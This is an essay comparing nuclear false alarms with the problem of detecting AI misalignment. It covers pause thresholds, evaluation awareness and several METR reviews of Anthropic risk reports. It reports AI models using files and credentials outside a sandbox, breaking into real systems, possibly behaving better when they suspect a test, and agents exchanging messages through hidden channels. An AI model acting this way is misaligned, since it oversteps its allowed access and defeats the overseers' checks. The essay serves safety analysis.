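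Cotra argues that researchers have not yet agreed how to measure the risk of AI systems trying to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to do well on the tests. Some narrower questions have clear answers, such as whether an agent entered a particular computer. Because a general suspicion of misalignment has no such clear answer, waiting a few minutes would not confirm or dismiss it, and a false suspicion could last for years.

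### The price of waiting

An American president could afford to wait because submarines at sea would survive a first strike. The value of waiting can be put more exactly. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible should act on a warning when the chance that it is real exceeds

*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

where *C* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* is the extra loss from not acting on a true one. For a nuclear launch, *C* is the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Survivable forces make *L* smaller, because the president can still retaliate after the attack. If *C* is 99 times as large as *L*, the president should not launch unless at least 99 percent sure.

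Petrov was right to doubt his alarm, but an AI company that was as sceptical of signs of misalignment could leave a dangerous system running. The cautious response to suspected misalignment is usually to stop using the model. A needless pause would lose the company money and perhaps its lead over rivals, but a misaligned model left running might do far more damage. If that damage would be 99 times as large as the loss from a needless pause, the company should pause once the chance that its suspicion is right reaches 1 percent.

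The figures are invented, and rivalry would raise the threshold. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it during a pause is much like a commander with missiles in vulnerable silos, who fears losing them by waiting. It would lose less by pausing if it kept an older model, or enough trained staff, to take over the work. This fallback would serve the same purpose as submarines, although it would reduce the losses from stopping rather than the danger of doing nothing.

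### What repeated tests can show

AI researchers can repeat a situation thousands of times and change one detail, as Vaid did by changing how a cheat was labelled. This is a large advantage over studying nuclear near misses, which are too few to give reliable rates and can't be rerun. Nobody could repeat the night of 27 October 1962 with a calmer captain on the submarine B-59.

Researchers can also look inside a model while it works, which historians will never be able to do for Savitsky. Vaid trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the open model Llama-3.1-8B had been given permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

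A developer can then retrain the model or replace it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent. The Strategic Air Command could change its officers' instructions, but it could not measure the effect this precisely.

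### When reality looks like a test

These advantages depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in real use. In November 1979, NORAD's computers presented a test as a real attack, whereas current AI models often treat a situation as a test.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports how often the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each record of an automated audit from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating this behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*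 (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The two percentages measure different things, since a model can consider this possibility without changing what it does.

A model may behave better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations and of tests it does not recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognised 43 percent of tests, it would misbehave in 5.7 percent of all tests. If it recognised 96 percent, the figure would be 0.4 percent, and the tests would make the model look 25 times safer than it was. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

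This is close to the worst case, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. In a post, cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, for better or worse. A model might also act worse in a supposed test because it thinks nothing is at stake. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had already warned in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that awareness of testing might weaken the results of alignment tests. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is therefore good evidence that Anthropic changed how its models behave in that sandbox, but weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

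A model that takes reality for a test could also do direct harm. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. NORAD's officers had the opposite problem in 1979, when they thought test data might be real and checked with the satellites and radars. Anthropic's guidance for Claude recommends that a model that suspects it is being tested should "behave as if the consequences may be real", which is a sound rule for avoiding both errors if the model follows it.

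### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

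The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions, so there is little reason to think the company softened the criticism.

The nuclear cases offer a partial parallel to advanced AI. The F-106s at Volk Field did not have the range to reach the Soviet Union, which limited the harm they could do, whatever else went wrong. A fighter's range stays the same, but AI companies keep making their models more capable, which weakens the protection that limited capability provides.

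Anthropic builds its argument in a similar order. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It is less confident about its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had unknown, pervasive misalignment. It also concedes that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

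Two other METR reviews reached similar conclusions about a different danger, that AI could take over research and development. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence indicated that the model could not do such work. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the risk from the July models as low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the same month, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought the new model probably could not fully automate AI research.

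After disclosing the break-ins, Anthropic also raised its own rating of misalignment risk from very low to low in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

### Lessons that survive the differences

The most durable lesson is that two checks are worth little more than one if they share a cause of failure, whether that cause is a relay station, a faulty test or a common training method. This is a fact about probability, so it holds whether or not the system has aims. It matters more if the system does have aims, because a misaligned system could exploit a weakness that all its checkers share. For AI, independence would mean using different models, human reviewers and kinds of evidence, and asking what could make them all wrong at once. It would also mean looking for hidden connections, such as a wiki through which agents can exchange messages.

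Another lesson is to guard the boundary between tests and live systems. When test data again entered NORAD's live system in March 1980, nobody mistook it for an attack, because officers knew that tests were under way. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the test before each run would probably have revealed the internet connection. This check works whatever the model's aims are, and whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

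Organisations also need to make a cautious response practical before they need it. In the nuclear case, that meant having forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders could wait before responding to a warning. For AI, it means being able to switch off a suspect system without losing something essential, and agreeing in advance who may do so. A hospital or an army that could no longer work without its AI would be under pressure to explain away a warning.

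Advice to distrust alarms applies poorly to AI, since a false alarm about AI usually does much less harm than a false alarm about missiles. Drawing reassurance from a clean record works even less well. Years without a nuclear launch came from weapons and procedures that changed slowly, while a year without an AI catastrophe is evidence about models that companies have already replaced. Outside reviewers may soon have better evidence than that record. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews to have different terms, after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access to its information.
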